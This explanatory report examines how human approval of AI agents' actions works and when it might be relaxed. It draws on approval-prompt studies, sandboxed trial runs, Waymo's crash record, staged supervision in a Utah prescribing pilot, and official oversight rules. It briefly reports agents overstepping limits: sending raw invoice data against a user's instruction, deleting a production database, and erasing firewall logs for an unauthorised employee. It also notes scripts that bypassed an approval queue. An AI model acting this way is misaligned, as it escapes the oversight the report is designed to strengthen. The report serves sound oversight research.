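More informative approval prompts seem to help a lot. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. In one, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looked fine unless the reviewer knew the agent had copied raw invoice rows into that file. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different approval prompt.

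| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught (*d*) | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's combined effect | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

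Most of the gain came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference could have ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The explanation also has to be right. The program that produces it missed about 11% of violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it, and a reviewer would have seen no warning of those.

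The last group refused 14% of harmless requests. In real use, at the database agent's error rate, reviewers who behaved this way would refuse about 750 good commands for every dangerous one they stopped. They could not keep this up for long, so they would start to approve more commands, and *d* would fall.

Running a command somewhere harmless is a more reliable way to find out what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files change and which network connections the command attempts. An approver sees that record, and the system then keeps or undoes the changes. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm got through in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. The new system blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with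 a harmless tool. The approver was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't give a *d* for people, but a person would have the same reason to prefer a record showing that the source code was deleted to the bare command `make clean`. The system can't undo an email or a payment, so it cuts off the network during the trial run.

Better displays can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a display that lists the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. Twelve people used it to judge finished work, half of it wrong. They found errors faster than with the standard display, but their accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the standard display.

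Another approach is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the agent's. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an experiment with 199 people in which such measures reduced overreliance where explanations had not, although participants liked the most effective versions least. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias.

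Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to predict which resources an action will affect before showing them the answer, but hasn't tested this. For a database, the reviewer could enter the number of rows they expect a command to delete, and a program could compare that with a trial run. If the reviewer expects 40 and the trial run deletes 40,000, the program should hold the command.

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 searches with known targets into 250 ordinary ones, and showed people where the target was after each planted search. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any extra false alarms. The planted searches mostly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting deletions might not help a reviewer notice a changed backup setting. In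 breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

The company can also measure *d* by planting errors, as planted failures test an automatic grader. If reviewers catch 59 out of 59 planted commands, the company can claim with 95% confidence that *d* is at least 0.95 for commands like those. The planted commands must be unable to run even if someone approves them.

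### What a supervised record measures

Suppose a company reviews 3,000 of an agent's commands, approves nearly all of them, and has no accidents. It might conclude from the rule of three that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 commands. But the record describes the agent and its reviewers together, and the limit on the agent's own failure rate is about

*p* = 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *d*))

where *n* is the number of reviewed commands. If reviewers catch 20% of harmful commands, the agent's own rate could be as high as one in 800. If they catch 95%, it could be one in 50. The better the reviewers are, the less a clean record reveals about the agent, and with perfect reviewers it would reveal nothing at all.

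A company can use the commands its reviewers refused to estimate how often the agent proposes harmful ones. If reviewers refused seven harmful commands out of 4,000, and they catch 70% of planted errors (*d* = 0.7), then the agent probably proposed about ten harmful commands, or one in 400. The company can make this estimate only if its log includes refused commands as well as those that ran.

| What to log | What a list of completed actions would hide |
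|---|---|
| Every proposal, including those refused or left to expire | Errors that the reviewer removed |
| Every edit made before approval, with the original text | An agent that always picks the wrong date range and a reviewer who always corrects it |
| Commands blocked by a fixed limit, and runs that someone interrupted | Near misses |
| A later judgement of whether each refused action was really harmful | Refusals due to taste or excessive caution |
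| Later reversals, repairs and complaints | Harmful actions that the reviewer approved |
| The agent's version, the type of task, the reviewer and the time taken | Changes in the agent, the work or the reviewer's attention |

Reviewers' edits are easy to overlook when an agent is judged by its approval rate. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would make the same kind of error every time if it worked alone.

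Even with a complete log, people can't fully predict how an agent will behave unsupervised. When a reviewer refuses the third step of a task, nobody learns what the agent would have done at the tenth. Users may also give a supervised agent different tasks from those they would give an unattended one.

### Delay, human error and accountability

Some situations don't allow time for approval. In the flammable-liquid tank example, the level could rise from the fixed limit's switching point to the shutdown point in 25 seconds. Half of the decisions with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt took more than 33 seconds. Slowing the pump should therefore not require a person's approval, though speeding it up still could. Where an emergency might justify skipping a gate, Jarmak recommends recording who skipped it, why, and what has to happen afterwards.

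People also make their own mistakes. In Yan's study, those who had to approve each action blocked about 6% of the necessary ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Jarmak describes a pathology study in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but not more frequent.

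The best argument for human approval is that tests can't cover everything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can't list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. A reviewer may know that auditors asked that morning to keep some old records, even though no system the agent can read contains that request. But Yan, Hossain and Dissanayake all scripted the faults in their experiments, so their results don't show how often people catch a problem that nobody anticipated. Reviewers may also lose this ability if they rarely use it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators lose the skills they need for emergencies when machines do the routine work.

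Accountability matters even when a reviewer catches nothing. Someone who must answer for an action has a reason to ask questions before it happens, and anyone it injures has someone who can explain it. But this works only if the reviewer understood the action and had the power to stop it. Jarmak built an approval queue for agents and later found that some scripts could bypass it when a component was missing, so a reviewer's refusal might not have stopped the action. A 2022 study by Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required. A reviewer who gets 16 seconds and a short description of the command is in much the same position, and naming that person as the approver mainly gives the company someone to blame.

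## Staged removal of supervision in driverless cars and AI prescribing

Driverless taxis are the clearest case so far of a learned system with unattended authority over people's lives. Nobody sits at the wheel or approves a turn before the car makes it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, removed its drivers years before it could prove statistically that its cars were safer than human drivers. It limited where the cars could go, then expanded the area as their record grew and provided most of that proof. Utah is now trying a smaller version of this approach with an AI that prescribes acne treatments.

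### Why miles alone could not settle the question

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

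Good evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs only 69 million miles without a death, compared with 476 million for one who starts out 10% confident.

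Waymo had driven far less than that distance when it began. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, put its total at just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even if nobody had died over those miles, the record would have ruled out only death rates more than 14 times the human rate.

Companies also counted how often test drivers took over from the car. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a falling count as a measure of safety. As the car improves, the person at the wheel may trust it more, watch it less, and fail to take over when they should, which would also lower the count.

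### From one service area to 271 million miles

Waymo has run robotaxis in a few cities since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The cars kept to mapped city streets and, in the early years, stayed off freeways. They had covered about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by March 2026. The total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, so the fleet drove about as far in those three months as in the four years to the end of 2024.

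That is almost exactly RAND's distance, yet Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone. At the average American rate, about three people would die over that distance, a count too small to show much, so the company compares more common kinds of harm. The table gives its results for all five cities up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the published reductions, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

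| Outcome of the crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

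The benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, because human crash rates vary by place. The benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. All the figures count crashes regardless of who caused them.

The best outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Its researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 64 in almost 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If the human rate is exact, a count of 64 crashes puts the true reduction between roughly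 60% and 76%.

The results varied by city. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars crashed 35% less often than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 71% less often in Los Angeles and 76% less often in Phoenix. Austin's figure went the other way, with 4% more crashes than human drivers would have, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance, so the Austin result is very weak evidence.

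### Disputes over the comparison

**The human benchmark.** Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can better answer the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven cars and 90% less frequent than for the newest ones.

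Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

Robotaxi companies write the crash reports that federal regulators publish. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the descriptions in those reports and judge which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how operators describe events, and used the recorded contact points instead.

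Jang also found that more than half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, with no one inside to injure. In one comparison, about 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. The figure was 44% for driverless cars carrying passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer for its overall record, but empty cars still distort comparisons of how severe each crash was.

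The law requires operators to report these crashes, and Waymo publishes enough data for others to repeat its calculations. But only Waymo has published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and a company with a bad record has less reason to do so. The IIHS result is not fully independent, because it relies on the same crash reports and on Waymo's mileage. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because other road users file them. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion.

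IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Some people suspect that robotaxis avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them, but any crashes this causes are too few to cancel the benefit.

A Waymo car can ask a person in a remote centre for help with a confusing scene. Critics question whether a car that needs such help is really autonomous. Waymo says the person supplies information while the car keeps driving itself, and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice. A remote worker could hardly prevent a collision that develops within a second, so the low crash rate must depend heavily on the car's own driving. But the crash record covers the cars and the remote staff together, much as a supervised agent's record includes the work of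 its reviewers, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform if nobody answered their requests.

It also does not show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and had only six of the 14 driving skills tested.

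### Confidence bootstrapping

A company that can't prove a system safe in advance can limit how much harm the system could do while evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), and work out how fast a fleet of driverless cars may grow. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through its next period of operation without an accident, which is much easier to answer than whether its accident rate is below one in 100 million.

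Suppose an assessor gives a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults at all. It has operated for some time without an accident, and the company wants to operate it for *k* times as long again. If *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far, the probability of getting through the next period is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*<sup>*k*+1</sup>] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. With *P* at 80% and *k* at 3, that value is about 0.6 and the answer is about 90%.

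Bishop and colleagues apply this to test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a month. The company wants to be 90% confident at each expansion that there will be no accidents, so each accident-free car-month justifies three more.

| Month | Cars on the road | Accident-free car-months so far | Further car-months justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

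After the third month, the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months. If the company added cars, it would use up the 39 car-months sooner.

The first month is the weak point because the assessor has no record yet, only the initial 80%. The risk of an accident could therefore be as high as 20%, twice what the company wants. One remedy is to keep a person at the wheel for that month and count every accident the person prevents as if it had happened.

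Uncertainty about whether a new system is safe can account for most of its risk, even when most such systems are excellent. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident no more than once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a newly certified model would face about a one in 1,000 risk of an accident, almost all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one, which shrinks with each safe flight.

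The faster a fleet grows, the sooner it exceeds the amount of operation its safety record justifies. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five industrial vehicles run for two years without an accident. Given the assessor's prior confidence, that record justifies five times as much further operation, or 600 vehicle-months. This would cover the same five vehicles for ten more years, but only about ten months if the owner starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the owner instead adds three a month for the first year, the period covered stays above 15 months throughout.

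Learned driving systems are unlikely to be faultless, so the paper's car example assumes only 80% confidence that accidents are rarer than one per 100 million kilometres. This approximation works for roughly the first 100 car-months. Over longer periods, even a good fleet will have an accident, and a single accident removes all the confidence this method provides. Losing all confidence after one accident is sensible in the first few months of a pilot, but a company running millions of miles a week needs ordinary crash statistics instead.

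### How much of the old record still counts

The method also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a safety record counts for when they change. In its example, a car has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer conditions, which an assessor is 90% confident are no more dangerous. Its 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

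A pooled record can hide this kind of problem. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) notes that a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. It proposes keeping a separate estimate for each situation, so good results in clear weather can't make up for missing data on heavy rain.

The quality of the log matters most after a failure. In work from August 2026, Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. As long as the monitor never fails, a log that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure supports the same claim as one that does. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of failure would need around 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes it into account would need about 10 trillion.

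The difference arises because the failure might be of a kind that a good monitor would almost never produce. If the assessor can't set a minimum for how often a good monitor produces each kind of failure, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence. An agent's log should therefore record whether the agent deleted something it shouldn't have or only refused a harmless request.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

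*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a staged removal of supervision on a much smaller scale. On 5 October, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

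The table shows what those numbers could establish if the reviewers found no serious errors.

| Patients without a serious error | Highest error rate not excluded at 95% confidence | Chance of this record if the AI makes a serious error once in 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |

Like any supervised record, the first row is evidence about the AI only if the serious errors include every prescription the physician had to stop or correct.

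Bishop and colleagues' formula also applies to the step from approval to later review. After 100 clean cases, 90% confidence that the next 400 will also be clean requires an initial confidence of about 82% that the AI makes no serious errors within its narrow job. That initial confidence has to come from the short list, the AI's earlier testing, and what the physicians know about how acne treatment goes wrong, not from the pilot's numbers.

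The argument for the pilot depends heavily on the likely harm being mild. An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients. With a cream, many of the likely mistakes lead to irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using it. Some could be worse, such as an allergic reaction or a treatment that is unsuitable during pregnancy. If the same AI chose doses of a blood thinner, 60 serious errors could mean 60 dangerous bleeds or clots, and 500 cases without a serious error would be far too few.

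A short list also yields more cases per drug for a given number of patients. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. If 500 patients were spread evenly over 200 drugs, there would be two or three cases of each. Renewals have the separate advantage that a clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient.

Weekly samples detect large changes better than rare errors. Suppose the AI treats 500 patients a week and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, while a physician checks 20 cases a week. The AI would make a serious error every two weeks on average, but the sample would include one only about once a year. Patients' complaints and pharmacists' queries would probably reveal the problem sooner, so the pilot should count those as well.

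### What general agents can borrow

**A bounded setting** is the easiest condition to copy. A company can restrict an agent to one database and three kinds of request, as Waymo restricts its cars to certain streets. But a car can read its position from a map, while an agent may not detect that an ordinary-looking request falls outside its job. Limiting where a car drives also doesn't rule out every hazard. A Claims Journal headline describes Waymo suspending its Atlanta service after its cars couldn't cope with floods, although they were still inside their permitted area.

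Companies can measure a driverless car's exposure to risk in miles. An AI agent's tasks vary far more than miles do, so a company should count the risky ones, such as requests to delete records, separately. Minor car crashes also provide early evidence about serious ones. Among human drivers, injury crashes are about 18 times as common as crashes with serious injuries. An agent's small mistakes may be a much poorer guide to its serious ones, because the fault that makes it misspell a name may be unrelated to the one that makes it delete a database table.

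Few companies have a human baseline for errors in office work. Police and insurers have recorded car crashes for decades, but hardly anyone counts how often a database administrator deletes the wrong rows. A company could start counting before it introduces an agent, and define errors the same way for both. Without a human error rate, it can say how often the agent fails but not whether people would do better. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which waiting for near-perfect cars leads to more deaths, because people go on crashing in the meantime. That case for early deployment is weaker when the human alternative isn't dangerous, as when an administrator keeps approving database deletions for another year.

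Most driving has **a safe fallback**, since a car can usually pull over and a company can recall its fleet. Nolla's AI could refer a patient to a doctor. An agent can hand back a request before it has changed anything, but it may have no safe way to stop halfway through a migration. The company deploying the agent should confine early unattended work to tasks the agent can abandon at any point.

**Rare changes of version** are the hardest condition to meet, and robotaxis don't fully meet it either. Waymo combines crashes from many software and hardware releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a precise comparison. It relies on tests and a safety case for each new release to decide whether that release is safe enough. An agent's owner may have no comparable tests, so the cautious course is to return to a few supervised tasks whenever the version changes.

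## Official rules and competing proposals for dropping approval

Utah's acne pilot has state permission and specifies the exact number of patients after which supervision loosens. A company that wants to stop approving a database agent's commands usually has no rules that specific to follow. National cybersecurity agencies have published voluntary advice. The European Union has passed a law requiring human oversight of some AI systems, but the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

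### Advice on AI that controls physical equipment

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The advice warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industry, and that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

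"Safety" here means preventing physical harm to people or property, so the warning doesn't cover a language model that drafts maintenance reports. The agencies expect companies to use language models mostly in their business networks, on data exported from the plant. They expect smaller predictive models to run closer to the equipment, doing jobs such as spotting a faulty motor.

The advice is looser for control decisions that aren't safety decisions. Owners should "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which is weaker than forbidding it. At the plant with the flammable-liquid tank, the agent should almost certainly not decide when to close the inlet valve in an emergency, but the owner could argue for letting it set the pump speed.

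For oversight, CISA tells owners to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log each component's inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody mistakes its actions for a person's. If an AI system only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. An AI that influences control directly needs more caution, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI rewrites the control logic, the owner can bring in a person whenever a reading passes a safety threshold or conflicts with a second sensor's. The agencies' most detailed example involves an AI with much less authority, a maintenance system with read-only access that can recommend stopping a machine but can't stop it.

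Adding AI to a plant also adds new ways for it to fail. The advice on failsafes is that owners should include these in their safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, and make sure that the process can return to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is a fallback only if the staff can still run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that they may lose that skill if they rely heavily on AI.

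### Advice on agents in general

Six agencies from five countries followed in spring 2026 with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which covers language-model agents of all kinds. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice rules out unattended authority over a critical system, at least until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

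The same document explains in detail how to approve high-impact actions, which would rarely arise if every organisation kept to low-risk work. The two parts are consistent if approval is meant to catch agents that go beyond low-risk work. An agent cleared for low-risk tasks should be unable to take on riskier ones by itself, and a person should approve system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person reviews it.

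The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The test results described earlier support this position. Most agents that both asked the user a question and took a forbidden action asked too late to prevent the action.

The agencies' advice on permissions includes an example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee isn't in the IT group allowed to modify those logs. If the agent had been able to write only to the software it updates, the log cleanup would have failed. The agencies also want the system to check permissions at every request, because an approval given at start-up can outlast the reason for it.

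The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to give agents little access at first, add autonomy in steps, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it. They also say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. An organisation that follows this advice would therefore be relying on evaluations that the agencies consider immature.

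None of this advice is binding, and CISA's document states that it doesn't override existing law. Nuclear plants and electricity grids therefore remain subject to their own regulators' rules on control systems, including rules that never mention AI. The UN's nuclear agency recommends that a protection system always give the same outputs for the same inputs. A rule requiring this would exclude a language model as companies usually run it.

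### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

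This duty is binding law, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed when it takes effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the European Commission, includes critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses.

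Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment took machines out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The maker of an AI-controlled press will therefore have to look for its oversight duty in those rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve actions in advance. A stop button lets a supervisor interrupt a system, which can work for slow processes but wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. A regulator could decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a fast action without approving it first, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

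The Act does require human approval for one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the text reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate. Despite these exceptions, the rule shows that lawmakers can require human approval no matter how well a system has performed.

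*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether a company has met the oversight duty, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, while an experiment with planted errors can show whether anyone presses it in time.

Companies that follow official European standards will be presumed to comply, but most of these standards don't exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the European Parliament lists the rest as still in development.

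### The missing number

CISA's advice includes a hypothetical business case for an AI that predicts generator failures. The case sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Data traffic must stay under 80% of the network's capacity, and the AI should give 30 days' warning. But the case requires only that failure detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare".

The official rules and guidance don't set numerical thresholds. CISA tells owners to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to running without AI, but lets them choose the values. The guidance on agents gives no failure rate at which an organisation may expand an agent's autonomy, and Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying what share of errors overseers must catch.

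A single acceptable failure rate for every system would make little sense, since the shutdown system for the flammable-liquid tank needed to be ten times more reliable without the basin than with it. IEC 61508 gives engineers a way to calculate the required rate from the hazard. The newer AI guidance calls for operators to assess risk but doesn't specify how much evidence a given level of harm requires. An operator has to choose the acceptable rate, decide what would demonstrate it, and defend both choices if something goes wrong. Two companies could therefore install the same agent for the same job, make opposite decisions about approval, and both be following the guidance.

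### A permanent floor

One response is to always require human approval for certain actions. Jarmak calls this a permanent approval floor and applies it to actions that could do more harm than any available track record could justify risking. In Jarmak's own system, agents may restart services without asking, but they need new confirmation each time they delete a directory tree, delete a code branch or overwrite a shared code history, however often these actions have gone well before.

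*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a stricter version in Singapore's framework for agents. In some of the framework's case studies, companies sort actions by severity, by whether they can be reversed, and by whether a person could realistically oversee them, then bar the agent from taking actions in the top tier. A person has to carry out those actions and can't just click "approve" on the agent's proposal, which also avoids much of the problem of inattentive reviewers.

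The best argument for a floor is that the most dangerous actions are often the rarest. The table uses invented frequencies and the rule of three to show how long a company would take to collect enough clean cases from its own work.

| Action | Frequency | Acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 50 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
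| Replace a password used by many systems | 1 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| Restart an industrial process | 4 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 years |

A company could run the missing cases in simulation, but it would have to show that the simulation resembles the real plant, including whatever caused the process to stop. An accurate simulation may be feasible for a password system, but it would be much harder to build for a chemical process after an unexplained shutdown.

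A minimum requirement for human approval is hardest to defend when a decision can't wait. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a typical approval procedure, in which the agent's action pauses and the system cancels it or keeps holding it if nobody answers in time. One of its examples is restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Waiting is usually fine in that case because the process has already stopped.

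Suppose malicious software is spreading through a hospital's network at three in the morning, and an agent proposes disconnecting the server that holds the medication orders. The attacker may destroy the orders if the agent waits five minutes for a person, but disconnecting the server unnecessarily would cut nurses off from the orders while patients need them. Either choice could hurt someone, and a rule that cancels the action when nobody answers leaves the server exposed to the attacker.

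Supporters of a floor can reasonably argue that most emergencies don't require an unattended agent. When something must happen within seconds, there is often a simple safe action, such as closing a valve, that a verified mechanism can take without an agent. An agent might also be too slow, since CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment.

The hospital has no such simple action, but its staff can make the decision in advance. They could authorise the agent to disconnect the server for up to ten minutes if two separate monitors detect the attack. They could also keep a recent copy of the orders on every ward. The agent would then act unattended, within limits that people chose when they had time to think. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that Australia's advice would let such autonomy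 grow only as confidence and assurance mature.

A permanent approval requirement therefore makes sense for actions that add danger, such as restarting the process or deleting the orders. If it also covers actions that reduce danger, it can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Earned autonomy

The second position is that approval requirements should relax as an agent proves reliable. An international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 took this view in its principle on human oversight of agents. Hospitals treat junior surgeons in a similar way. Unlike a permanent approval requirement, this approach gives developers a reason to collect evidence of reliability.

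Jarmak recommends widening authority one step at a time and separately for each type of action. Even if an agent has restarted services hundreds of times without error, that doesn't show it can safely replace passwords. A mistake in replacing passwords could lock operators out of the tools they need to fix the mistake.

It is less clear when an agent should move to the next step. Jarmak cites a practitioner, Priya C, who suggests promoting an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, but offers no measurements to support this. An agent with 19 unchanged approvals out of 20 meets the threshold, but at 95% confidence, its true correction rate could be as high as 22%. With 950 out of 1,000, the upper limit is about 6%. Neither record would be good enough if the corrections included changing which database a command deletes.

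Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels for coding agents and specify the evidence that each requires.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | Apply every change | None |
| 1 | Edit files | Approve its steps | An accurate log of which edits succeeded |
| 2 | Edit files without approval for each step | Review unverified or disputed work | Every claim of finished work checked or flagged, and no leaked passwords |
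| 3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | At least 95% of completion claims checked, and exact file versions traced between agents |
| 4 | Merge and release software | Set policy and review audits | A signed record for each change, tests with known answers, and automatic demotion |

An agent would hold a level of authority for only one class of task, and would lose it automatically if a measurement crossed a limit, for example after a model upgrade. The automatic loss is an advantage over a one-time decision, because companies are slow to take back permissions that save them time.

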